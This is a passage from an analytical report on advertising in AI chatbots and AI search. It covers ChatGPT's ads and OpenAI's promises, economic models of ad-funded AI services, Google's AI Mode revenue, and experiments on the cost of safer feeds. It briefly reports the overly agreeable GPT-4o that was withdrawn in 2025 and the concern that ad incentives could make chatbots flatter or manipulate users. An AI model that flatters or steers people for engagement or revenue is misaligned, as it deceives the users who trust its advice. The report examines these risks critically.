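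Battelle doubts that OpenAI is serious about the goal, because the company has been moving away from the product that carries the ads. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, an app for office tasks that gives chat a smaller role and competes with Anthropic for paying customers. Executives had told the Financial Times that chat was "dead" as ChatGPT's main interface. This suggests that, at least in mid-2026, competition for subscribers mattered more to OpenAI's plans than ad revenue. However, the mobile app remained a plain chatbot and could still carry plenty of ads.

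### What OpenAI promises about time and answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that conversations stay private from advertisers, and that people keep control over the ads they see. Hitzig summarises the company's rule on time spent as a ban on optimising engagement *solely* to generate more ad revenue. Because of the word "solely", a team could pursue daily users to win subscribers or impress investors, which would also raise ad revenue, without breaking the rule.

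At the Cannes advertising festival in June, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company was moving "from the attention economy to the intelligence economy" and wanted its ads judged by whether they helped people get things done. OpenAI's pricing partly supports this. By August, most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at results such as purchases, so a short conversation about laptops could earn more than a long one about loneliness. But this also gives OpenAI an incentive to turn more conversations towards things people can buy, which a chatbot can do without keeping anyone talking for longer.

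Hitzig worries that OpenAI is building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules later, though she does not think ads are wrong in themselves and expected the first ones to follow the principles. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden motive. She fears that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect. She compares OpenAI with the young Facebook, which promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later ended the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving people more control had made private information public.

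Facebook's history cannot prove what OpenAI will do. OpenAI has more to lose from broken trust, since people who suspect that advertisers influence ChatGPT's advice can easily switch to another chatbot, whereas leaving Facebook meant leaving one's friends. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and from businesses. But keeping its promises costs it little while ads bring in a dollar per user. Facebook's commitments weakened gradually as its advertising grew, so OpenAI's good behaviour in its first year of advertising is weak evidence of what it would do if ads brought in $83 per user.

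Some changes already go in the direction Hitzig predicted, though none clearly breaks a promise. In February OpenAI spoke of guardrails against narrow targeting, and by August it was offering "custom audiences", a term that usually means lists of particular people an advertiser wants to reach. OpenAI has also gone from one simple ad format to several, and Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* reports that bigger changes are coming. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as conversations with a business-sponsored agent. People reach the agent by clicking an ad, so ChatGPT's own answers can stay independent, but they are then talking to a chatbot that a seller pays for, inside an app they trust because advertisers can't buy its answers.

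Hitzig proposes three other ways to keep AI widely available. Businesses that use it to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that funds free access, much as American telephone companies contribute to rural service. An independent board, with members representing users, could make binding decisions about which conversations OpenAI may use for ads. Or users could place their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them, as members of the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA do.

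The surcharge is the only one of the three that would replace ad revenue, and it becomes harder to adopt as that revenue grows. A 10% charge on $10 billion of business sales would raise $1 billion, as much as ChatGPT's ads did at August's rate, but replacing $100 billion of ad revenue would take a hundred times as much. A board would leave the incentive in place but limit how OpenAI could act on it. The board would be easiest to set up now, before its decisions could cost the company much.

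### What outsiders could check

OpenAI said in March that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish those measures. According to the marketing agency Noble Studios, OpenAI's David Dugan said in Cannes that people were dismissing ads half as often as at launch and that ads had not measurably changed how they used the app. People may be dismissing fewer ads because the ads have improved, or because they have stopped bothering to close them.

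| Promise | Possible sign of erosion | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | ChatGPT recommends a brand more often after it starts advertising | Ask the same questions many times, with ads on and off |
| No ads near sensitive topics | Ads appear beside talk of illness or distress | Use test accounts and data from volunteers |
| Conversations stay private | Shops receive details that a person gave only to ChatGPT | Inspect what the ad links and tracking code send |
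| OpenAI does not pursue engagement solely for ads | New versions flatter people more or ask more questions about shopping | Put a fixed set of prompts to every version |
| People control their ads | OpenAI cuts the number of messages for those who turn ads off | Record the limits over time |

Testing whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers takes a lot of data. If ChatGPT recommends a mattress brand in 20% of relevant answers, a researcher would need about 6,500 answers with ads on and 6,500 with ads off for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. Both sets are best collected from the free version, because subscribers may receive a different model, which could also change the recommendations. The comparison would still miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone. A researcher could reveal that bias by tracking brands from before they began advertising, along with similar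 brands that never advertised.

Outside researchers have begun to study ChatGPT's ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Buchodi's study shows that researchers can use volunteers' traffic to learn how the ads and tracking work. Repeating such studies every few months would show whether ads were becoming more frequent or moving into conversations that OpenAI had excluded.

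OpenAI's promise about engagement is the hardest to check from outside. If ChatGPT became more flattering after ads arrived, the cause could be advertising, competition with other chatbots, or another training mistake like the one in April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads. Knowing which measures OpenAI uses to approve new versions would help distinguish these causes. If new versions had to raise ad revenue to be approved, advertising would be shaping the chatbot itself, even if OpenAI kept the ads separate from the answers.

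## When showing ads pays: economic models of AI services

OpenAI has to decide which conversations carry ads and which of its plans are ad-free. Economists have recently modelled both decisions. Their models simplify heavily, but they specify exactly when ads are worth showing, so their predictions can be compared with what companies do.

### The choice at each question

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a question-answering service and the users of its free version. In each round, a user asks a question and the service answers with or without an ad. The user then reads the answer or turns to an alternative, such as a rival chatbot. The service earns ad revenue only when the user reads an answer with an ad. Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce.

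Each answer someone reads also affects later rounds. Good experiences with ad-free answers make people more likely to return and, once enough of these experiences have accumulated, to subscribe. Repeated ads make them more likely to leave for good. Subscribers pay a fixed price every round, see no ads and, in the main version of the model, never cancel. The service tries to maximise its total profit over time, counting a dollar received later as worth less than a dollar today.

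For any one question, the service compares two amounts:

*With an ad = chance the user reads it × ad revenue − inference cost + future value of the user after an ad*

*Without an ad = − inference cost + future value of the user after no ad*

The inference cost is the same in both, so it cancels. The service should show an ad only if

*chance the user reads it × ad revenue ≥ future value after no ad − future value after an ad*

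The left side is the immediate payoff from the ad, and the right side is the long-term value of leaving it out.

Suppose that 80% of people read an answer with an ad. Leaving the ad out raises the chance that someone eventually subscribes by 0.02 percentage points. If a subscriber is worth $100 in future profit, this increase is worth 2 cents. Leaving the ad out also raises the chance that the person keeps using the free version by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth another cent if a free user is worth $10. The long-term value of leaving the ad out is 3 cents, so an ad must earn at least 3.75 cents per reader to be worth showing (0.8 × 3.75 = 3). It would be worth showing a mattress ad that earns 10 cents per reader, but not a 1-cent ad beside a history question.

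| Change to the example | Chance of reading | Long-term value of no ad | Ad revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 3 cents | 3.75 cents |
| Ads are twice as likely to drive the user away | 80% | 4 cents | 5 cents |
| A subscriber is worth $200 | 80% | 5 cents | 6.25 cents |
| The user will never subscribe | 80% | 1 cent | 1.25 cents |
| A better rival draws readers away | 50% | 3 cents | 6 cents |

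The last row assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers does not shrink as rivals improve. But ads and ad-free answers affect people only if they read them, so a strong rival could reduce the long-term value as well as the immediate payoff. If the 3 cents fell in proportion to readership, to about 1.9 cents, the ad would still need to earn 3.75 cents and competition would make no difference. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that competition reduces advertising therefore depends on this assumption.

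Inference cost also affects the case for showing an ad to someone who is about to subscribe. The service has more reason to leave out the ad and move that person to a paid plan if free answers become more expensive, and less reason if serving subscribers becomes more expensive.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated 300 users over 20 rounds under eight sets of market conditions. Never showing ads earned more than always showing them in all eight, and deciding question by question whether to show one did best. But under that policy, between 130 and 285 of the 300 users ended up subscribing. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users paid. About 1% of X and Grok's monthly users paid in March 2026. So most real users are closer to the row for people who will never subscribe, where even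 a cheap ad is worth showing.

One simulated result is also hard to interpret because the comparison changes two things at once. The service earned nearly twice as much when questions were less profitable for ads, but in the simulation a question's ad profitability also affects how likely people are to read an ad-free answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the service giving up less ad revenue when it left ads out. That doesn't explain why a service that never showed ads, and so had no ad revenue to give up, did three times as well under the same change.

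### Designing a menu of plans

A service can also sort people by offering them different plans. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a monopoly platform publishes a menu of plans, each with an answer quality, an ad load and a price. People differ in how much they value quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform knows the distribution of these values but not any individual's value. Each person then picks a plan or leaves.

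A person who values quality at *θ* and chooses a plan with quality *q* and ad load *a* gains

*θ × q × (1 − δa) − price*

where *a* runs from 0 (no ads) to 1 (the maximum), and *δ* is the share of quality that a full ad load destroys. Ads might do this by making people trust the answers less, or by making them hold back information that would have helped the chatbot. The platform collects the price and the ad revenue, and pays for computing, which costs more for each further improvement in quality. Ji and colleagues also assume that better answers make ads more valuable, since a system that understands a request well can find a more suitable ad.

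Without ads, the platform gives nothing useful to the half of its users who value quality least. For example, an extra unit of quality may be worth 0.4 to one of these users, but offering it makes the cheap plan more tempting to the 60% of users who value quality more. To stop them switching down, the platform has to cut their prices by a total of 0.6 for each 0.4 user it serves, for a net loss of 0.2.

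Advertising can cover the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a full ad load cuts quality by 60%, which makes the cheap plan less tempting to everyone else and reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.08. Each unit of quality also adds 0.2 to ad revenue, and this extra revenue more than covers the remaining loss. The platform therefore offers this person a useful service that a subscription-only business would not.

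Working through that example for three people gives the following results. Useful quality is what remains after the ads have done their damage.

| Value placed on quality | Useful quality: no ads → ads allowed | Price | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.12 |

The person at 0.9 still gets the best plan without ads but pays about 7% more for it. The middle plan is now a worse alternative, so the platform can charge more for the premium plan without people switching down. The middle plan is worse partly because it now carries ads. The platform also lowers its quality, because ads reduce what people will pay for quality and the extra ad revenue doesn't make up the difference. Keeping premium subscribers from switching down makes it more profitable to worsen the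 middle plan, but it isn't the only reason the platform does so.

Some experimental evidence suggests that platforms have to worry about subscribers downgrading. In four experiments with 1,063 participants, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found that adding one ad-supported plan attracted users of a free service but also led paying subscribers to downgrade. Offering two ad-supported plans, one with a low fee and fewer ads, reduced the downgrading. They explain this reduction partly by people's tendency to choose the middle option, a tendency that Ji and colleagues leave out.

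### Limits on ads and cheaper computing

If a government limits the ad load, users see fewer ads but the platform has less reason to fund good answers. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a full ad load reduces quality by 90%. Users' total gain is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 if the government bans ads, and 0.049 if it caps the ad load at 78% of the maximum. The moderate limit works best because it improves the cheaper plans while leaving enough ad revenue to fund the lowest tier. Premium subscribers also benefit, because the platform has to charge them less when the alternatives are better.

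Limiting ads does not always help users. In the earlier example, where ads reduce quality by 60%, the platform still gives a quarter of users no useful service. A slight limit on ads would increase that share and reduce users' total gain. To tell whether a limit would help, lawmakers would need to know how much ads reduce quality and how much of the service ads fund, and companies publish neither figure.

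Cheaper computing has clearer effects. The platform improves its answers and shows fewer ads on the middle plans, because ads take more value away from users when the answers are better. In the 60% example, halving the cost of computing expands the ad-free group from 15% to 22% of users. No user ends up worse off. Total ad revenue can still rise, since better answers make the remaining ads more valuable. In a variant where that benefit gradually levels off, Ji and colleagues find that halving the cost raises ad revenue by about 3.6%.

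### Whether ad funding leaves users worse off

Ji and colleagues assume that people know what each plan is worth to them. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) instead assume that ads can mislead some people. Their model has a platform with entertaining content, a company selling one product, and two kinds of users.

The platform first offers the company an ad load for a fee, and may also charge users to join. The company sets the price of its product, and users decide whether to join the platform. Those who join see the content and the ads, and an ad can make the product look like a good or bad fit. Finally, everyone decides how much to buy. Sophisticated users know how often an ad makes an unsuitable product look good, while naive users underestimate this.

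Suppose a product suits half of all people. Its ad appeals to 80% of those it suits and 40% of the others, but naive users think the second figure is only 10%. After seeing an appealing ad, sophisticated users think there is a 67% chance that the product suits them, while naive users think the chance is 89%. After an unappealing ad, the estimates are 25% and 18%, respectively. Across everyone who sees the ad, sophisticated users' average estimate stays at 50%, so their total demand does not change. Naive users' average estimate rises to 61%, so they buy more.

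In this model, the company gains only from advertising to naive users, so the platform designs its service for them. If the platform must choose between ads and subscriptions, and naive users are more than slightly wrong, it shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users end up worse off than if the platform did not exist, because they buy too much of a product that often does not suit them. Sophisticated users also lose, because the extra demand lets the company raise its price for everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the overall harm is greater when the platform can offer an ad plan to one group and a subscription to the other.

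Competition does not solve the problem. Two companies with identical products would normally undercut each other, but ads persuade different people that one or the other suits them better, so both companies can charge more. A platform with fewer ads also struggles to win over naive users, who overrate how much they learn from ads. A tax on ad revenue can make users better off in the model, but the best arrangement for users still includes some ads, because a complete ban would discard useful information.

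Evidence from Facebook points the other way. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension cut the number of ads they saw by 82%, yet they spent only 6% more time on Facebook over six weeks. For others, it replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for different people. This reduced their time on Facebook by 13% over nineteen weeks, which suggests that people get some value from well-matched ads.

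The researchers then used these results to simulate a Facebook funded by subscriptions. Profits were similar, but users gained more under advertising, because a fee would drive away far more people than ads do. When simulated users could choose between ads and a fee, about 17% paid to avoid ads.

These findings conflict less with the model than they first appear to. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured how much people valued Facebook by asking how much they would accept to give it up for four weeks. People who bought a poor product because of a misleading ad may value Facebook as much as before, and the survey cannot detect a price rise that affects everybody. The simulation also holds the quality of Facebook's content constant, so it leaves out any tendency of advertising to reward harmful posts. It assumes people would pay only a twentieth of what they would demand to give Facebook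 up, which makes subscriptions look less attractive.

Neither study is about chatbots. Acemoglu and colleagues say their model is less suited to pure search, where people mainly want an answer and can't choose between plans. ChatGPT is partly like search, since people ask it questions, but they can also pay to avoid ads. If people trust ChatGPT more than a social network, they may be more likely to believe an ad that appears below its answer.

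### Harm to others and unhelpful use

None of the models includes people affected by someone else's use of the service, such as a woman whose photograph a user edits. When Zhang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues extend their models to social welfare, they count only the user's benefit and the service's profit. By that measure, a better tool for undressing people in photographs would count as an improvement, because its users would value it more.

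Adding the harm to the cutoff rule would not change when the service shows an ad. Suppose one image edit in 1,000 causes $200 of harm to the person in the picture, an average of 20 cents per edit. The harm is the same whether or not an ad appears while the image loads, so it cancels out, as the inference cost did. It matters only to whether the service should make the edit at all, and neither model lets the service refuse a request. The average harm is ten times the 2 cents assumed earlier for an ad during image generation, but a company that does not pay for the harm would ignore it even if it could refuse.

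The models also poorly represent features that make people use a service more without helping them. In the question-by-question model, reading an ad-free answer always adds to good experience, whether the answer was useful or merely flattering. The overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would have counted as a success, because users liked it. Acemoglu and colleagues separate what people believe from what they get, but only for the advertised product. Their model holds fixed the time each user spends on the platform, so it cannot show whether ad funding encourages features that prolong that time.

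### Comparing the predictions with the platforms

ChatGPT's mix of plans with and without ads looks much like the menu in the economic model. This is weak evidence for the model, since streaming services sell similar menus and a company could copy them. A better test would be whether ad-free plans become more expensive when ads arrive, as the model predicts. Researchers would have to separate the effect of ads from the effects of ongoing changes in AI models, usage limits and computing costs.

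OpenAI introduced ads while Anthropic and Google were becoming stronger rivals, although the model predicts that a service facing stronger competition will show fewer ads. OpenAI's need for money may explain this. Zhang and colleagues find that a service that puts less weight on the future shows more ads, and a company with large computing bills may not be able to wait for free users to subscribe. Anthropic had kept its chatbot free of ads, which is closer to what the model predicts.

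X's decision to put Grok's image tool behind a paywall fits the cutoff rule better, because X earned far more from a subscriber than from showing ads to a free user.

A company that rarely sells chatbot subscriptions might still leave ads out of its chatbot if it earns money from the same users in other ways. Meta, for example, shows its assistant's users ads elsewhere in its apps, which makes a free user more valuable to keep. If a free user in the first example were worth $40 instead of $10, an ad in the reply would have to earn 7.5 cents instead of 3.75 to be worth the risk of driving that person away.

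## Google's AI answers: a popular feature that competes with its own ads

Google's AI answers appear on the page where Google sells its most valuable ads, whereas Meta's chatbot mostly competes with ads elsewhere in its apps. When someone searches for running shoes, Google shows ads from shops and charges a shop when the person clicks. If an AI answer recommends a pair, the person may never click an ad, and Google earns nothing. Google could lose a lot of money this way. Search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

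### AI Overviews, AI Mode and their ads

AI Overviews are short summaries that Google has shown above the ordinary results for some searches since 2024. AI Mode works more like a chatbot. People ask a full question, get an answer with links, and can ask follow-ups. Google opened it to all American users in May 2025 and offers no setting to turn off either feature, according to Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?* People who want plain links have to choose the "Web" filter. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

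Ads can appear around or inside an AI Overview. In AI Mode, Google places labelled sponsored listings alongside the answer (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google showed these listings only in the United States until late October 2026, when it added ten countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria. Brazil, Mexico and Britain were due to follow by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*).

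American users now also see ads after follow-up questions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* that ads for phones and phone cases appeared after two turns of one conversation on November 6.

Longer questions are harder to match with ads. Advertisers traditionally bid on keywords such as "waterproof phone". Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary searches. Someone might ask for a phone that survives rain, lasts two days and costs less than $400, and no shop will have bid on that exact request. AdExchanger explains that Google's AI Max tool deals with this by bidding on searches the advertiser did not choose. According to Google's guidance to advertisers, the system that places ads inside an AI Overview considers the summary as well as the question. If the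 summary mentions protective cases, a case maker's ad may fit even though the person asked only about phones.

Google automatically includes advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns in AI Mode, and advertisers cannot opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*). Google also doesn't break down ad results by turn of the conversation, so a shop can't tell whether an ad shown after a user's fourth question sells less than one shown after the first, and can't bid less for it.

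### Do people click less?

The Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. The participants made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What people did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

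The summaries probably caused only part of these differences. Google shows them more often for questions and long queries, and someone who wants a single fact may be less likely to click even without a summary. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

The summaries appeared on fewer than a fifth of searches, so even if they caused the whole gap, they would have reduced total clicks on ordinary results by about 8%. If they appeared on half of all searches, the reduction would be 23%. These figures don't include clicks on ads, so they are better evidence of a loss to publishers than of a loss to Google.

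*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a later study that tracked more than 1,000 users and also found that Google's AI search sent fewer clicks to websites. The study found that people disliked the experience. Rising use is consistent with this, since people who dislike the AI answers cannot turn them off.

Google usually replies that its AI features send "billions of clicks to websites every week". PPC Land contrasts this claim with click data pointing the other way. Google has said that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 96 billion a week, so three billion clicks would be about three for every 100 searches. Google's claim doesn't show whether AI answers reduce clicks, because Google has not said how many clicks the same searches would have produced without them.

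### More clicks, but slower growth

Clicks on Google's ads are still increasing. Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an analysis of Alphabet's quarterly filing. Together these imply growth of 12.3% (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123), close to the 12% rise in search revenue. About two-thirds of the growth therefore came from more clicks and one-third from higher prices.

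Search revenue had grown faster earlier in the year, by 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second, according to *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The filing shows that the slowdown came mainly from paid clicks. Over the first nine months, paid clicks rose 11% and the price per click rose 4%, so click growth must have slowed from roughly 12.5% in the first half to 8% in the third quarter, while price growth hardly changed.

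At the same time, the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) points out that Pichai did not give the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many searches lead to a paid click. But search growth rose while click growth fell, so the trend in clicks per search was worse than earlier in the year. The comparison is imperfect because paid clicks also include clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

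The filing contradicts a stronger claim in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) that fewer people are clicking on Google's ads. Landymore's example is a marketer who cut one client's monthly search ad spending from $2,000 to $500 because AI took up so much of the results page. Some advertisers may well be leaving, but others have more than replaced their spending. AI answers may reduce clicks on the ads beside them, but total clicks can still rise because AI Max puts ads on searches that previously had none.

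### What Google says about earnings

In 2025 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as searches without them. This could mean that the summaries don't hurt ad revenue, that Google compared different kinds of searches, or that fewer people clicked on ads but each click cost more. By July 2026, according to PPC Land, Schindler was describing the earnings more vaguely, as "encouraging".

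AI Mode is doing worse. Schindler blamed the third quarter's slowdown on "lower monetization" in AI Mode, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). He added that most AI Mode queries were incremental, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them.

These two statements fit together only if the remaining queries matter a lot. A search that would never have happened cannot reduce revenue, however little it earns. AI Mode can reduce revenue only through the ordinary searches it replaces:

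*Change in revenue = revenue from AI Mode queries − revenue from the ordinary searches they replace*

The table shows the change per 100 AI Mode queries if an ordinary search earns 4 cents. All the figures are illustrative and exclude computing costs.

| Share replacing ordinary searches | AI Mode earns 2 cents a query | AI Mode earns 1 cent | AI Mode has no ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$1.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
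| 40% | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$1.60 |

AI Mode had no ads outside the United States during the third quarter, so the last column applied there. Part of the shortfall was therefore Google's own choice, and that part may shrink as Google introduces ads in more countries. Another part may last longer, because advertisers usually pay less to reach people who have not yet decided what to buy. Schindler said many AI Mode queries come at this stage, which he called "upper funnel".

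The number of queries also depends on what Google counts as one. If it counts each follow-up, a search that becomes a five-question conversation adds five queries to the total instead of one, even if the person sees fewer ads than they would have on an ordinary results page.

### Why Google released it anyway

There are three plausible explanations, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
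|---|---|---|
| Defence against chatbots | Google expands AI answers even where they earn less | AI Mode earns less, and Google has kept expanding it |
| More searches | Total ad clicks rise even if fewer searches lead to one | Paid clicks are up 8%, but their growth has slowed |
| Better ads | AI answers earn at least as much per search | Roughly true of AI Overviews by Google's account, but not of AI Mode |

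Google has evidence for the second explanation. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) credits AI Overviews and AI Mode with faster growth in searches, including commercial ones. But other changes could have caused that growth, and Google has not published a long A/B test, which could settle the question.

The threat from rival chatbots best explains why Google launched AI Mode, which it kept offering without ads outside the United States. Google earns 4 cents from an ordinary search and 1 or 2 cents from one in AI Mode, but it earns nothing if the user switches to ChatGPT. A search engine funded by subscriptions would have the same reason to respond to chatbots. Advertising still matters because it is the business Google is defending.

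Investors have now given Google a reason to show more ads in AI Mode. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value, about two years of search revenue at the third-quarter rate. The next day, one user posted that the AI Mode button had disappeared from their browser, and some websites presented this as a sign that Google was pulling back from AI Mode. Rijo found no confirmation from Google, which was adding ads to AI Mode in ten countries that week.

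### What publishers lose

Many searches carry no ads because advertisers have nothing to sell to the person searching. If an AI Overview answers a question about the causes of the First World War, Google loses no ad click and pays only for the computing. The history website that would have got the visit loses the chance to show ads or sell a subscription. Google can gain from an answer that hurts the publisher, even when the answer relies on that publisher's work.

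Google shares part of the loss, because it also sells ads on other companies' websites and apps. Alphabet's filing shows the number of those ads fell 14% in the third quarter. Lost visits could be one cause, but so could publishers switching to other ad sellers. This business brought in $7.45 billion in the quarter, less than an eighth of search revenue, so protecting it is a weak reason to hold back AI answers.

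Publishers mainly complain that they have had no real choice. Google let them keep their text out of AI Overviews by blocking previews, but this also removed previews from their ordinary search results, which makes people less likely to click. A publisher that blocked Google entirely would disappear from search.

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over this in September 2025, accusing it of using its dominance in search to make publishers supply material for AI answers. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews sent visitors to a wider range of websites. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode on unfair terms. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed letting publishers refuse this use without leaving ordinary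 search results.

If publishers had an effective right to refuse, Google would bear more of the cost, since it would have to pay them or send them enough visitors to keep their material. Without that right, Google's only reason for restraint is that AI answers will eventually have less to draw on if publishers can't afford to write new articles. But ChatGPT and other chatbots draw on those articles too, so Google would get only part of the benefit of supporting publishers and has a reason to leave the expense to others.

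### Wrong answers on health

A wrong summary can also harm people, who may trust it because it appears above everything else. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that an AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A cancer charity said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who don't get enough calories may become too weak for treatment. Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that these vary between patients, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought they were healthy.

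Google said many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and the summaries linked to reputable sources. It later removed AI Overviews for some of the searches about liver tests. Links are a limited safeguard if people click them as rarely as they did in Pew's study, where they did so in 1% of visits.

Ad revenue is a poor explanation for why Google keeps risky health summaries. If Google removed one, the ordinary results and any ads beside them would remain, so it might earn more, and it would save the computing cost. The commercial reason to keep the summaries is that people now ask chatbots about their symptoms, and Google does not want to lose those users. Competition for users may therefore weaken safety even where ad revenue gives Google a reason to be cautious.

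### The Gemini app

Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, had reached a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua. Google's expansion of ads that month covered AI Mode but not Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had said in January that the company had no plans to put ads in the app. That statement did not commit Google to keeping Gemini free of ads.

Subscriptions are the clearest source of income so far. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai called the first quarter the company's best ever for consumer AI plans and said the Gemini app was the main reason.

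Google has less need than OpenAI to sell ads in its chatbot. If Gemini earned about $1 per user a year from ads, ChatGPT's rate in August, it would bring in $1 billion a year, or 0.4% of Google's annual search revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google can afford to give that up while it competes with ChatGPT for users. It can also test ads in long AI Mode conversations and later bring the formats that work to Gemini.

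## Experiments on what safer design costs

Platforms can use their own A/B tests to learn what a safeguard costs, but they publish few of them. Outside researchers have had to either change what people see without the company's help or persuade the company to cooperate. Most of the experiments below concern ordinary feeds and music streaming. Two concern chatbots, and none tests an ad inside a chatbot's reply.

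### Hiding toxic posts

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 social media users in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at Americans on desktop computers. Everyone installed a browser extension. For the first two weeks it only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them, chosen at random. Software estimated the share of people who would find each post or comment rude or disrespectful enough to put them off a discussion, and the extension hid anything above 30%, which was about 7% of posts and comments. The platforms' algorithms kept serving both groups equally toxic material.

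| Change per person per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Visits | No clear change | −1.4 (−24%) | −0.9 (−22%) |
| Ads | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | Not measured |

The number of ads on Facebook fell about three times as much as the time people spent there. Facebook places ads between posts in the feed, and people scrolled through 25% fewer posts, so the number of posts matters more for revenue here than time spent. The researchers also counted ads that the extension had hidden, so hiding does not explain the drop. But they had to identify Facebook ads from their text, using a language model tuned and checked on only 199 posts. The estimated drop in time is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15%.

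People who had posts hidden from them spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social networks such as Reddit. A platform that is alone in hiding such posts therefore loses some of its users' time to rivals, as Meta argued about its limits for teenagers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list this shift among their main findings in the abstract of the paper's latest revision, from May 2026.

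Engagement fell even though people may not have wanted the hidden posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet participants seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. People can be drawn into a nasty argument they would rather not have seen. This probably applies to the public threads in which Grok posted altered photographs, since people who see a shocking picture want to look at the replies. It applies less to a private chatbot, where there are no replies from other people to read.

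The participants were heavy desktop users, and the extension hid much more than a platform would normally remove. It also changed the feed for one person at a time. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, people would probably write fewer of them, because the treated participants' own posts became 25% to 30% less toxic. The extension could also have put people off by slowing pages down, though on Twitter it typically hid a post within 0.4 seconds. In January 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski registered a test of whether such delays affect people's experience of Facebook (*Perception of browser extension*). Their pilot suggested that the delays do not.

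A much larger experiment fits the same pattern. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that people who saw less toxic content also shared less of it, mainly because they looked at fewer posts altogether.

### Why a short test can miss most of the effect

Six weeks may be too short to see how people change their habits. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment that Pandora, an American music-streaming service, began in June 2014 and that covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora scheduled three, four or six ad breaks an hour for nine randomly chosen groups, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each break. A large control group kept the usual schedule. Because Pandora could not always find a suitable ad, the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

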